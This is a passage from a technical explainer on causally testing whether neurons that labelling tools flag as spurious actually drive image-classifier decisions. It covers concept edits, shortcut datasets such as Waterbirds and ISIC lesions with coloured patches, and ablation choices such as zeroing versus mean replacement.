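# Checking causally whether a flagged spurious neuron drives classifier decisions

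## What a neuron's label says and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into classes, such as benign and malignant skin lesions. It contains thousands of small computing units called neurons. Since 2017, researchers have built tools that give each neuron a short label, such as "grass" or "table lamp". Some labels name things that should not matter for the task, like a watermark or a ruler next to a lesion. Auditors treat a neuron with such a label as a sign that the classifier may be basing its predictions on the wrong thing.

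A neuron's label describes the images that excite it, but the neuron may respond strongly to rulers, for example, and have almost no influence on the diagnosis. Whether it has any influence is a causal question, so answering it requires changing something in the image or the network and recording what happens to the output.

### Neurons, logits and spurious concepts

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. In these networks, "neuron" refers to a whole channel, or feature map, which contains one filter's responses at every position. Researchers usually average these responses to get a single activation per image.

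The last layer of a classifier is a linear one that does the actual classifying, and the layer just before it is the penultimate layer. For each class the last layer computes a logit, a raw score that the network afterwards converts into a probability. With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters for the decision. This difference is the margin:

margin (malignant minus benign) = b + d₁z₁ + d₂z₂ + … + dₙzₙ

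Here zᵢ is the activation of penultimate neuron i, dᵢ is the difference between its weights for the two classes, and b is a constant. With the cut-off at equal probability, the classifier predicts "malignant" when the margin is positive. Each penultimate neuron adds one term to this sum, but a neuron in an earlier layer has no term of its own because it affects the margin only through later layers.

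A concept is spurious when it correlates with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines that class. In a well-documented case, some skin-lesion photographs in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) show a coloured patch, a calibration chart, beside the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard classifier on these data and then pasted patches into malignant test images. The share of cancers the classifier detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

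That classifier had learned a shortcut, the usual name for reliance on a spurious concept. The experiment established this without examining the network's internals, so it does not show which particular neurons, if any, transmit the patch's influence to the diagnosis.

### How a neuron gets its label

Every labelling tool runs a set of probe images through the network and records the neuron's activation on each. It then searches for words that fit the images that activate the neuron most. The tools differ mainly in where the words come from.

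The oldest approach labels a neuron by measuring how much its strongest activations overlap with annotated concepts in images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a dataset assembled for this purpose, in which most concepts are marked with the exact pixels they occupy. For each neuron, it took the region of image positions with the top 0.5% of activations, then divided the area this region shares with a concept's pixels by the total area the two cover. A neuron counts as a detector if this ratio exceeds 0.04, and the concept with the highest ratio becomes its label. The method can only return annotated concepts, so a neuron that responds to calibration charts gets no useful label unless the dataset includes them as a concept.

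*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without the annotations. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, to score how well each entry in a word list (20,000 common English words in most of the experiments) fits each probe image. Each neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations across the same images. Labeling all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, takes about four minutes, but in a check of 500 random neurons, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5%.

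Other tools generate labels as free text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which trains a captioning model on human descriptions and applies it to the 15 images that excite a neuron most. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used off-the-shelf models instead. One model captions the top images, and another condenses the captions into a few candidate labels. An image generator then draws new pictures of each candidate, and the tool selects a label mainly by how strongly these pictures excite the neuron. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, extended this approach to ten rounds, with a language model proposing new concepts based on earlier scores. One neuron was first labelled "pool table", but it responded more strongly to weightlifting, which the model proposed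 in a later round.

Flagging then means comparing labels with expectations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that scores each neuron against a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones, with melanoma classifiers among its examples. From here on, a flagged neuron is one whose label names a concept that somebody has judged irrelevant to the task.

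### Why the label is only a correlation

The simplest problem is that a tool can name the wrong object when two objects often appear together in photographs. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) describes a neuron for cartons that a tool may label "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons, and a neuron for spider webs that several tools labelled "spider". The paper's remedy is to pair each image that activates the neuron with a very similar image that leaves it below its average activation, and to look for what only the first image contains.

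In one of their skin-lesion examples, several tools labelled a unit "trichoscopic close-up", a way of photographing hair and scalp. The unit belonged to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. An auditor would flag that label as an artefact of the camera. But similar images that did not excite the unit were taken with the same technique, and the contrastive method produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks", a feature of the patient. Acting on the original label would have removed medical information.

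Two labels drawn from the same top images can differ greatly in quality. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" for one neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18. They then checked how often each concept activated the neuron, and found a rate of 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat".

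Checks of this kind, with fresh or generated images, go somewhat beyond correlation because the experimenter picks the concept and observes the neuron's response. They improve the label, but none of these measurements involves the classifier's output. LINE, for example, needs only the neuron's activations, not the network's weights. If someone replaced the classification layer's weights with random numbers, the classifier would be useless, but every label in the penultimate layer would stay the same.

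Predictions can change completely while the labels stay the same, and the reverse can happen too. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of a scene classifier, so that each new unit became a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, yet a matching counter-rotation in the next layer gives a network with identical outputs.

Bau and colleagues state that their score does not measure how well a representation discriminates between classes, and *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* acknowledges that a neuron's top image regions do not completely characterise its function in the network. Dreyer and colleagues criticise CLIP-Dissect for not investigating how the network uses its concepts, and they add relevance scores that estimate each neuron's contribution to a prediction. These scores help in choosing which neurons to test first, but they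 are estimates made without altering any neuron.

Work on language models shows most clearly how wide the gap between a neuron's label and its influence can be. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish a concept that a neuron encodes from one that the model uses. They examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, sampling 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best-scoring labels. The neurons were active on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels, and only half of the inputs that activated a neuron fitted its label.

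They then intervened on the neurons. For a neuron labelled with years, they might give the model the prompt "The year after Y is" and replace the neuron's activation with the one it had when the prompt contained a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts named in their labels to the output. This shows that a high label score is no substitute for the intervention, but it is weak evidence about how often flagged neurons matter in two-class image classifiers, which may well behave differently.

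### Three links to test separately

The claim "this spurious neuron drives the classifier's decisions" combines three statements:

1. The concept excites the neuron.
2. The neuron's activation changes the output.
3. The concept changes the output through that neuron.

Labelling provides evidence only for the first statement, and the nail-streak example shows that this evidence can be wrong. To test the first statement properly, one adds the concept to otherwise identical images and compares the activations. To test the second, one keeps the image fixed, changes the activation and measures the change in the margin. A neuron can easily pass one test and fail the other. For example, a neuron that detects patches perfectly has no direct effect on a two-class decision if its weights for the two classes are equal, and a neuron with large weights may be responding to the lesion instead of the patch.

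A neuron can pass both tests while the third statement is still false, because that statement is about size. Suppose that adding a patch lowers the margin by 4 and raises the activation of a penultimate neuron labelled "coloured patch" by 0.5, and that the neuron's weight difference d is −0.4. The neuron responds to patches and pushes towards "benign", but its term in the sum changes by only 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2, a twentieth of the patch's effect. The rest runs through other neurons, so silencing this one would leave the shortcut almost intact.

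This multiplication gives the exact answer for a neuron in the penultimate layer, but generally not for one in an earlier layer, because later layers may amplify or cancel its signal. To test an earlier neuron, the experimenter has to add the patch while holding the neuron at the value it had on the patch-free image, and measure how much of the patch's effect disappears. A mixed neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is even harder to assess because its influence on the output may be large but have little to do with patches.

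### Two datasets with known shortcuts

Testing any of this requires a classifier whose shortcut is known in advance. Researchers mostly use Waterbirds or the ISIC skin-lesion collection with its coloured patches. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are in front of water and 95% of the landbirds are in front of forest, so the background is an easy and usually correct clue.

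Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious concept. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on both datasets and measured its accuracy in each group. Their ISIC training set contains no malignant image with a patch, so they inserted patches artificially for the test.

| Group | Training images | Share of its class | Test accuracy |
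| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,518 | 95% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 185 | 5% | 78% |
| Waterbird on land | 55 | 5% | 46% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,037 | 95% | 91% |
| Benign, no patch | 6,314 | 53% | 92% |
| Benign, patch | 5,526 | 47% | 99% |
| Malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 100% | 57% |
| Malignant, patch | 0 | 0% | 37% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, here 46% for Waterbirds and 37% for ISIC. It brings out failures that an average hides. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. (Their average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it comes out higher than averages over a balanced test set.)

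The background causes much of the failure on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues varied the share of training birds on the "wrong" background. Accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 84% with no correlation between bird type and background to 74% when 25% of the birds were on the wrong background, 46% at the usual 5%, and 22% at 0%.

Still, worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. On ISIC, the classifier correctly identifies 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one, so only the 20-point drop is associated with the patch. In Waterbirds, three landbird species are mislabelled as waterbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), so correct predictions for those birds count as errors.

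With a dataset of this kind, the easiest test is to add the concept to images and check whether the margin changes. This should come first, because if the margin doesn't change, there is little effect for the neuron to mediate. The next step is to intervene on the neuron itself, either by ablation (replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the image) or by forcing its activation high or low. The experimenter should decide beforehand which outcome to record, since accuracy can stay the same while the margin shifts considerably. The experimenter should then compare any effect with the effect of the same intervention on other, similarly active neurons. If there is no effect, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may carry the same information and compensate. The last step is to silence flagged neurons as a repair and run a new test on images to check whether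 the classifier still uses the shortcut.

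## Testing the concept on images before touching the neuron

Two experiments need only an unmodified classifier and images in which the suspected concept has been added, removed or synthesised. Recording the neuron's activation tests whether the neuron's label is right, and recording the classifier's output tests whether the concept affects decisions at all. The same edited images can serve for both, because one pass through the network produces both the activation and the logits.

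### Does the concept excite the neuron?

The quickest check compares the neuron's activations on synthetic pictures of the concept, which some labelling tools can generate, with its activations on ordinary photographs. Researchers often summarise the comparison with the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random control photograph. An AUC of 0.5 means that the activations don't separate the two sets, and 1 means that every concept picture activates the neuron more strongly than every control. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.95 for labels from their tool LINE and 0.84 for labels from CLIP-Dissect, over six combinations of network and training data.

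A high AUC still leaves some doubt about what the neuron detects. A generated image of a volcano also shows a mountainside, a sky and probably some smoke, and the neuron could be responding to any of these. Removing the object from a real photograph is a stricter test because the rest of the scene stays. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this on neurons in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. They took scene photographs that strongly activated a neuron and had an image-editing model remove the object named in the neuron's label. Removing the volcano reduced the "volcano" neuron's activation to nearly zero, and removing the train did the same for the "steam train" neuron. Removing or altering a barometer also reduced the "barometer" neuron's activation.

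These are individual examples, and the results across a wider set of edits were less consistent. The editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something unrelated. For one neuron, the activation fell in five of six edited photographs and rose in the sixth. The edited image also sometimes had a different resolution from the original, which may lower activations regardless of content. When an edit fails to reduce the activation, either the label or the edit could be at fault, and someone has to inspect the images to find out which. Zaigrajew and colleagues recorded how the edits affected activations but not the predicted class. The results therefore support the labels without showing whether the neurons influence the classifier's decisions.

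Some disturbance is unavoidable, because removing an object means filling the hole with something else. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) measured how large this side effect can be in VGG19, an older convolutional network. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, they took the 100 images with the highest activations and pasted a random patch into one corner. The average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.84 with a patch 32 pixels wide, to 2.68 with 48 pixels and to 2.41 with 64 pixels. A meaningless edit therefore lowered the activation by 5% to 19%, depending on its size.

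The filler can also change the prediction, a problem known as missingness bias. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) describe a way to avoid this in vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares and process them as a list of tokens (196 in the model they describe). The experimenter can delete a token without replacing it and record how far the confidence in the correct class falls. Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so the method does not work on them. It also deletes only one square at a time, so a background such as sand might look unimportant if it fills dozens of squares, because the others remain after each deletion.

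For other networks, the experimenter can make a control edit by using the same editor to remove an unrelated object of about the same size from the same photograph, then compare how far each edit lowers the neuron's activation. Both edited images share any artefacts of resolution or retouching, so the difference between the two falls in activation is a fairer estimate of the concept's contribution.

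### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

The test so far checks whether a concept raises the neuron's activation. A concept can also lower it. Hesse and colleagues studied this case and say that such a neuron encodes the concept's absence. The neuron has a negative connection to something that detects the concept, and a positive input from elsewhere that keeps it active when the concept is absent.

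Labelling tools based on a neuron's most activating images will miss concepts that suppress the neuron, because those images lack them. Hesse and colleagues therefore searched for the image patches that activated each neuron least and pasted them into the 100 images that activated it most.

| Patch pasted into a corner | VGG19, average activation | ResNet-50, average activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
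| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches suppressed the neurons far more than random patches did. The difference was statistically significant for 2,036 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of the ResNet-50 and for all 512 in VGG19. These counts probably make the phenomenon sound more specific than it is, because Hesse and colleagues picked the patches for their low activations, and almost any neuron with some negative weights will have something that suppresses it. But the suppression carried over from the patches' own images to quite different ones. Some of the patterns also made sense. For example, patches showing Leonbergers, a breed of dog, suppressed a neuron that was important for recognising border collies.

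Hesse and colleagues took images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important penultimate neuron for each, and pasted that neuron's eight least activating patches along the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that shows a Leonberger is also positive evidence for the class "Leonberger". When they let the patches suppress neurons but not excite them, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. So suppression does affect decisions, but most of the 84% came from the new objects the patches added.

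Their experiment on skin lesions is more worrying for shortcuts. They built a training set in which every benign lesion had a synthetic coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. A classifier trained on these images learned the shortcut so completely that it recognised none of the malignant lesions once they had a patch. They then trained another classifier, penalising any contribution of the patch's pixels to the "benign" score. This one recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one.

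This can happen because a patch can shift the margin towards "benign" either by raising the benign logit or by lowering the malignant one, and the penalty covered only the first route. Penalising both routes raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%. Hesse and colleagues regard the bias as largely removed, because the classifier's accuracy on patch-free images (81%) equalled that of a classifier trained without the bias. But accuracy on patch-free images doesn't measure a patch's effect, and 43% is still 45 points below the rate for malignant lesions without a patch.

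A neuron could transmit the patch's influence in the same way. Suppose a neuron pushes towards "malignant" and becomes less active whenever a patch appears. The images that activate it most would all be lesions without patches, a tool might label it "dark mole", and no auditor would flag it. The list of flagged neurons can therefore omit some that carry the shortcut. When testing a concept, it is worth recording the whole layer's activations and looking for falls as well as rises. If possible, the experimenter should read the values before the network's activation function, because the most common one (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero, which hides how strongly the concept suppressed the neuron.

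### Where many of the flags come from

Much of the work on spurious neurons in large classifiers starts from the flags that Singla and Feizi (2021) collected in *Salient Imagenet* for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, since the neurons of such "robust" networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five penultimate-layer neurons that contributed most to the class's logit. They measured a neuron's contribution by multiplying its average activation on images that the network assigned to the class by its weight for that class.

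Five crowd workers then judged each of the 1,160 pairs of neuron and class. They saw the five images that excited the neuron most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to excite the neuron more. Singla and Feizi counted the neuron as spurious for that class if most of the workers decided that it responded to the background or to a separate object. The workers' judgments marked 160 pairs as spurious, across 93 classes.

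These flags are better than labels alone in one respect, because the selection already uses the network's weights. A flagged neuron adds a comparatively large amount, on average, to the logit of its class. But a neuron that adds the same amount to every image would also rank high, even though it distinguishes nothing. The workers also judged only what they could see in a few images and heatmaps, so the method is likely to miss spurious signals with no clear location in the picture. Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples.

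After the labelling, the researchers selected the 65 training images that most activated the neuron in each pair of class and neuron, and used the neuron's activation map to mark the relevant region in each image. They then added random noise to either the spurious regions or the core regions (those belonging to the object) and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. For the class "drake", a male duck, noise in any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5. Across four standard classifiers, they found no significant difference overall between the accuracy drops from spurious and core regions.

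Adding noise is a crude way to remove part of an image, and it is open to the same objection as any other filler. Comparing core and spurious regions helps because both receive the same kind of noise, although the regions may differ in size. The more important limitation is that the test provides no evidence that the flagged neurons themselves cause anything, even in the network they came from. Singla and Feizi used the robust network's neurons to find the regions, then tested other networks on them. The test shows that those other networks rely on parts of the picture outside the object.

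### Generating images that drive a flagged neuron

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, took some of these flagged neurons and changed photographs in ways that raised or lowered their activations. Their method relies on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates an image from random noise and a text description. It has three steps:

1. Find the noise and the text settings with which Stable Diffusion reproduces a real photograph.
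2. Adjust them gradually so that the neuron's activation goes up, or down, with a penalty for altering the part of the picture that shows the animal.
3. Record the classifier's confidence in the animal's class before and after.

The generator gets no information about what the neuron is supposed to detect. For a neuron flagged as spurious for "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. For one flagged for "prairie chicken", the same happened with dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly with the activation.

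Augustin and colleagues also estimated how much of the activation came from outside the animal. The share was 77% to 86% for four neurons flagged as spurious and 31% to 50% for four core neurons. This fits the crowd workers' judgements, but the method inflates all of these shares because it mostly leaves the animal unchanged, so the extra activation has to come from the background.

The sand result comes close to what an auditor wants to know, since the same images affect both the neuron and the decision, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Adding sand to the picture will change the activations of many neurons, and the flagged one may contribute little to the increase in confidence. In the same paper, high activation went with high confidence when the images came from DiG-IN. Singla and Feizi's technique of altering pixels drove the neurons even higher, but it produced artificial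 patterns and mostly reduced confidence in the class. The rest of the picture, and therefore the rest of the network's activity, must account for the difference.

Augustin and colleagues also edited photographs of other classes, a fireboat and an alligator, to raise the activity of a combination of neurons that the *Spurious ImageNet* project had flagged for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and this spurious concept was enough to make the classifier predict "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still plainly visible and nothing in the pictures resembled a shark.

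The search can only find concepts that Stable Diffusion can draw, so a failure to produce a revealing image is weak evidence that a neuron is harmless. This limit could matter a lot for medical images. Dreyer and colleagues had no suitable generator for skin lesions, so they edited real test images in their melanoma experiment.

### Does the concept move the decision?

To find out whether the concept matters at all, the experimenter can ignore the neurons and look only at the output. For a classifier with two classes, the most useful number is the average change in the margin when the concept is added to otherwise identical images:

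concept effect = average of [margin with the concept − margin without it]

In the earlier example, where a coloured patch lowered the margin by 4, the concept effect was −4. Any later estimate of how much of the shortcut runs through a neuron will be a share of this number, so it is worth measuring carefully. As with activations, part of the change may come from the edit itself rather than the concept. Hesse and colleagues compared two ways of adding a coloured patch to malignant lesions. When they added it in the same way as in the training data, the average malignant output fell from −0.06 to −0.73. When they pasted in a patch of the kind they used on ImageNet, it fell to −0.98, a drop over a third larger.

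With many classes, one can instead show the classifier the spurious concept without the object and see whether it predicts the object anyway. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the ImageNet class "Ox". Their tool had matched several penultimate neurons relevant to a ResNet-50's "Ox" predictions with spurious concepts, including "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person". This is unsurprising, as many photographs of oxen show farmers working with them.

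They then generated images of these concepts with no ox in them and compared the "Ox" logits with those for real photographs of oxen. The test comes from earlier work on SpuFix, a method for repairing shortcuts. It again uses the AUC, which here is the probability that a random photograph of an ox gets a higher "Ox" logit than a random image with only the spurious concept. For example, if three ox photographs have logits of 12, 9 and 7, and two concept-only images have logits of 8 and 3, the ox photograph has the higher logit in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A low AUC means that the classifier has trouble telling the concept from the object.

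The AUC was above 0.98 for images with a single concept. For images that combined all three concepts, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91. "Ox" was among the classifier's five most likely classes for more than half of these images, whereas a class picked at random from 1,000 would be in the top five 0.5% of the time.

The two measures give rather different impressions, and the AUC needs careful interpretation because it only compares the concept with the real object. If oxen typically get a logit of 15, unrelated images get 0, and a cart gets 8, the cart has moved the logit more than halfway to an ox's, but the AUC is still close to 1. The scores above 0.98 therefore do not show that palm trees or carts have little effect by themselves. Testing that would require comparing the concept-only images with generated images that contain neither the concept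 nor an ox. This would also address another weakness of the test, that one set consists of photographs and the other of synthetic pictures.

Dreyer and colleagues ran the same test on VGG-16, a network whose relevant neurons matched "cart" and "savanna" but not "palm tree". When the generated scene showed an Indian person pulling a cart in a savanna, the AUC was below 0.9 for both networks. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet-50 reacted much more strongly than VGG-16. This is encouraging for the labels, since the ResNet-50 is the network with a palm-tree neuron. But the test compares only two networks, which differ in many other ways, and it doesn't show how much of the response passes through that neuron.

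### When a failed test ends the inquiry

If the concept does not move the margin, the experimenter can usually stop. This applies to every neuron with the same label, so the output test can save more work than the activation test. A few conditions have to hold first:

- The measurement should use the margin or the logits, not just the predicted classes.
- The images should cover every class. A patch might do nothing to lesions that already look clearly benign and a great deal to malignant ones.
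- The test should include combinations that are common in the training data, as the "Ox" scenes with several spurious concepts show.
- The sample should be large enough to detect an effect of the size that would matter.

Even then, the concept could raise the margin through some neurons and lower it through others, with the effects roughly cancelling out. In that case, the flagged neuron would influence the margin even though the total effect is close to zero. This may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know whether watermarks change diagnoses, but the effects might not cancel on a different set of images.

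The activation test fails if neither adding nor removing the concept changes the neuron's activation. If the edited images look right, this means the neuron's label is wrong. But the classifier may still use the concept through other neurons, including ones that nobody flagged. The neuron may also respond to a different spurious concept, in which case it needs a new label and a new test.

Passing both tests does not show that the neuron drives the classifier's decision. Sand may excite the flagged neuron and raise the confidence in "fiddler crab" while other neurons that respond to sand cause the entire increase. Further edits to the images cannot rule this out as long as these neurons and the flagged one respond alike. The experimenter has to keep the image fixed and change the neuron.

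## Ways to silence or set a neuron

To silence or set a neuron, the experimenter runs an image through the network but overwrites the neuron's activation before it reaches the next layer. The later layers then compute the output from the altered value. Common deep-learning software can do this in a few lines of code. The experimenter can also edit the weights, which changes the network for every later image.

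| Operation | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroing the activation | Sets it to 0 on every image | What does the classifier predict if the neuron never fires? |
| Mean replacement | Sets it to the neuron's average over a set of images | What if the neuron gives the same typical signal for every image? |
| Resampling | Inserts the neuron's activation on another image | Does it matter which image the signal comes from? |
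| Zeroing the outgoing weights | Cuts the neuron's connections to the next layer | What if later layers receive nothing from the neuron? |
| Zeroing the incoming weights and bias | Cuts the neuron's connections to the previous layer | What if the neuron receives nothing? |
| Activation setting | Forces the activation high or low | Can the neuron move the decision by itself? |

### In the penultimate layer, arithmetic is enough

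Researchers can calculate the effect of silencing or setting a neuron in the penultimate layer without running an experiment. The neuron contributes to the margin only through the term dᵢzᵢ, its weight difference times its activation. Replacing zᵢ with a constant c therefore changes the margin by exactly dᵢ(c − zᵢ). It changes a single class's logit by wᵢ(c − zᵢ), where wᵢ is the neuron's weight for that class. If researchers change several of these neurons at once, the effects add up.

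The "coloured patch" neuron from the earlier example has d = −0.4. If its activation is 0.2 without the patch and 0.7 with it, setting the activation to zero raises the margin by 0.08 on the patch-free image and by 0.28 on the image with the patch. The patch then lowers the margin by 3.8 instead of 4.

Setting the neuron to 0.3 instead changes the two margins by −0.04 and +0.16. The difference is again 0.2 because subtracting one change from the other cancels c, so every constant removes the same amount of the concept effect in this layer.

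The constant still affects the predictions. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every image carries no information about any of them, but if d = −0.4, zeroing it raises every margin by 2 and may turn many benign predictions into malignant ones. Someone who only counted changed predictions would think the neuron was important. Replacing the activation with its mean would leave every margin unchanged.

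### Screening a long list

The formula makes it cheap to screen thousands of neurons. Singla and Feizi's score can rank a neuron highly even if it is equally active on all images, so for a suspected shortcut it is better to calculate

dᵢ × (average activation with the concept − average activation without it)

from pairs of otherwise identical images. Added up over the whole penultimate layer, these terms equal the concept effect exactly, since the constant b cancels. Each neuron's share of the effect can be read off directly.

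The terms can be positive or negative, so a neuron's share of the concept effect can exceed 100%. If one neuron contributes −5 and another +1, the concept effect is −4 and the first neuron's share is 125%. The second neuron counteracts the shortcut, so silencing it would make the classifier rely on the concept more.

Such cancellation can greatly distort a count of the components behind a prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted the components needed to account for most of a single prediction by a language model. The count was between 3,000 and 200,000 when the total included opposing contributions at their absolute size, but only a few dozen when measured against the net contribution. It is therefore sensible to report the net effect and list the opposing neurons separately.

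A neuron in any layer can be ruled out immediately if it is never active on the task's images, since zeroing it changes nothing. The images checked should include some with the suspected concept, because a neuron may be silent on ordinary test images but active on those. In the penultimate layer, neurons with a negligible weight difference can also be ruled out immediately, provided that their activations are not unusually large. A neuron with a weight difference of only 0.01 moves the margin by 0.5 if its activation varies by 50, while one with a weight difference of 0.4 moves it by only 0.2 if its activation varies by 0.5.

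Earlier layers have no such formula, so the experimenter has to run the later layers separately for each neuron, though each run can start from the layer's stored activations. Incoming weights are a rough guide to which neurons to test. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) added up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Silencing neurons with larger totals tended to reduce accuracy more, both overall and for the worst-affected class.

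This is less informative in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel using averages collected during training. In these networks, doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights makes no difference once the averages have adjusted.

Attribution scores are usually a better guide. The simplest multiplies the planned change in activation, c − zᵢ, by the gradient, which is the rate at which the margin changes with the activation. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. The score is exact in the penultimate layer but can be wrong in earlier layers, because a gradient describes only small changes. For example, if a later neuron computes max(0, z − 1) and z is 3, the gradient is 1, so the predicted fall in that neuron's output from zeroing z is 3, but the true fall is 2. If z is 0.9, the gradient is 0, so the score is 0 even though raising z to 3 would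 increase the output.

Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the gradient over many steps between a baseline and the actual activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that the scores for a whole layer add up exactly to the difference in output between the baseline and the actual activations. But the method changes all the neurons' activations together, so a neuron's score generally differs from the effect of silencing that neuron alone.

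Attribution also doesn't show what a neuron detects. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, recommend combining it with methods that link neurons to concepts. Flagged neurons already have labels that link them to concepts, so attribution can narrow the list and ablation can test the neurons that remain.

### When zero does not mean "off"

Zero seems the obvious value for silencing a neuron, but its meaning depends on where in the network the experimenter applies it. In many convolutional networks, a channel passes through a convolution, then batch normalisation, then ReLU. Batch normalisation turns an input x into

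γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. After the ReLU, zero is the normal value of an inactive neuron. Before batch normalisation it may be nothing of the kind. With μ = −2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, an input of zero comes out as 2. An experimenter who zeroes the channel at that point has switched the neuron on for every image.

Editing the incoming weights can lead to the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues silenced a neuron by setting its weights and bias to zero. If batch normalisation follows, its γ and β must also be zero. In a ResNet, each block adds its output to a copy of its input. Zeroing a channel inside the block leaves that copy unchanged, so the safe place to intervene is after the addition and the final ReLU.

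Setting a neuron to zero, even at the right point, may disturb the next layer. If the neuron is usually active, the next layer's stored averages include its usual contribution, so removing it shifts that layer's inputs on every image. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero arbitrary for this reason and repeats its main experiments with mean replacement.

Neurons that a concept suppresses need separate treatment, because zeroing them can imitate the concept's presence. Hesse and colleagues found significant suppression in 615 of the 768 last-layer neurons of a vision transformer, and also in the convolutional networks described earlier. In the earlier example of a neuron that pushes towards "malignant", a coloured patch might silence the neuron completely. Zeroing it on all images would then make its output for every lesion the same as for a lesion with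 a patch. The patch could no longer act through this neuron, but the predictions would shift towards "benign", as if the shortcut had become stronger.

Zeroing all the outgoing weights has the same effect on the output as zeroing the activation, so it carries the same risks. It is convenient for a permanent repair. In the last layer, the experimenter can zero only the weight to one class, which is useful when a concept is spurious for that class only. For example, sand is a good reason to predict "sandbar" but not "fiddler crab".

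Further training may make the zeroed weights nonzero again. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) warns that blocking their gradients does not prevent this under Adam, a common training algorithm, because Adam also uses earlier gradients to update weights. Resetting the weights to zero after every training step fixes the problem.

### Choosing a replacement value

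A replacement value can harm a prediction in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes the information the neuron carried about the image. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network may treat the image as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. An experimenter who wants to know what the neuron contributes needs to measure the effect of deletion, and spoofing exaggerates that measurement.

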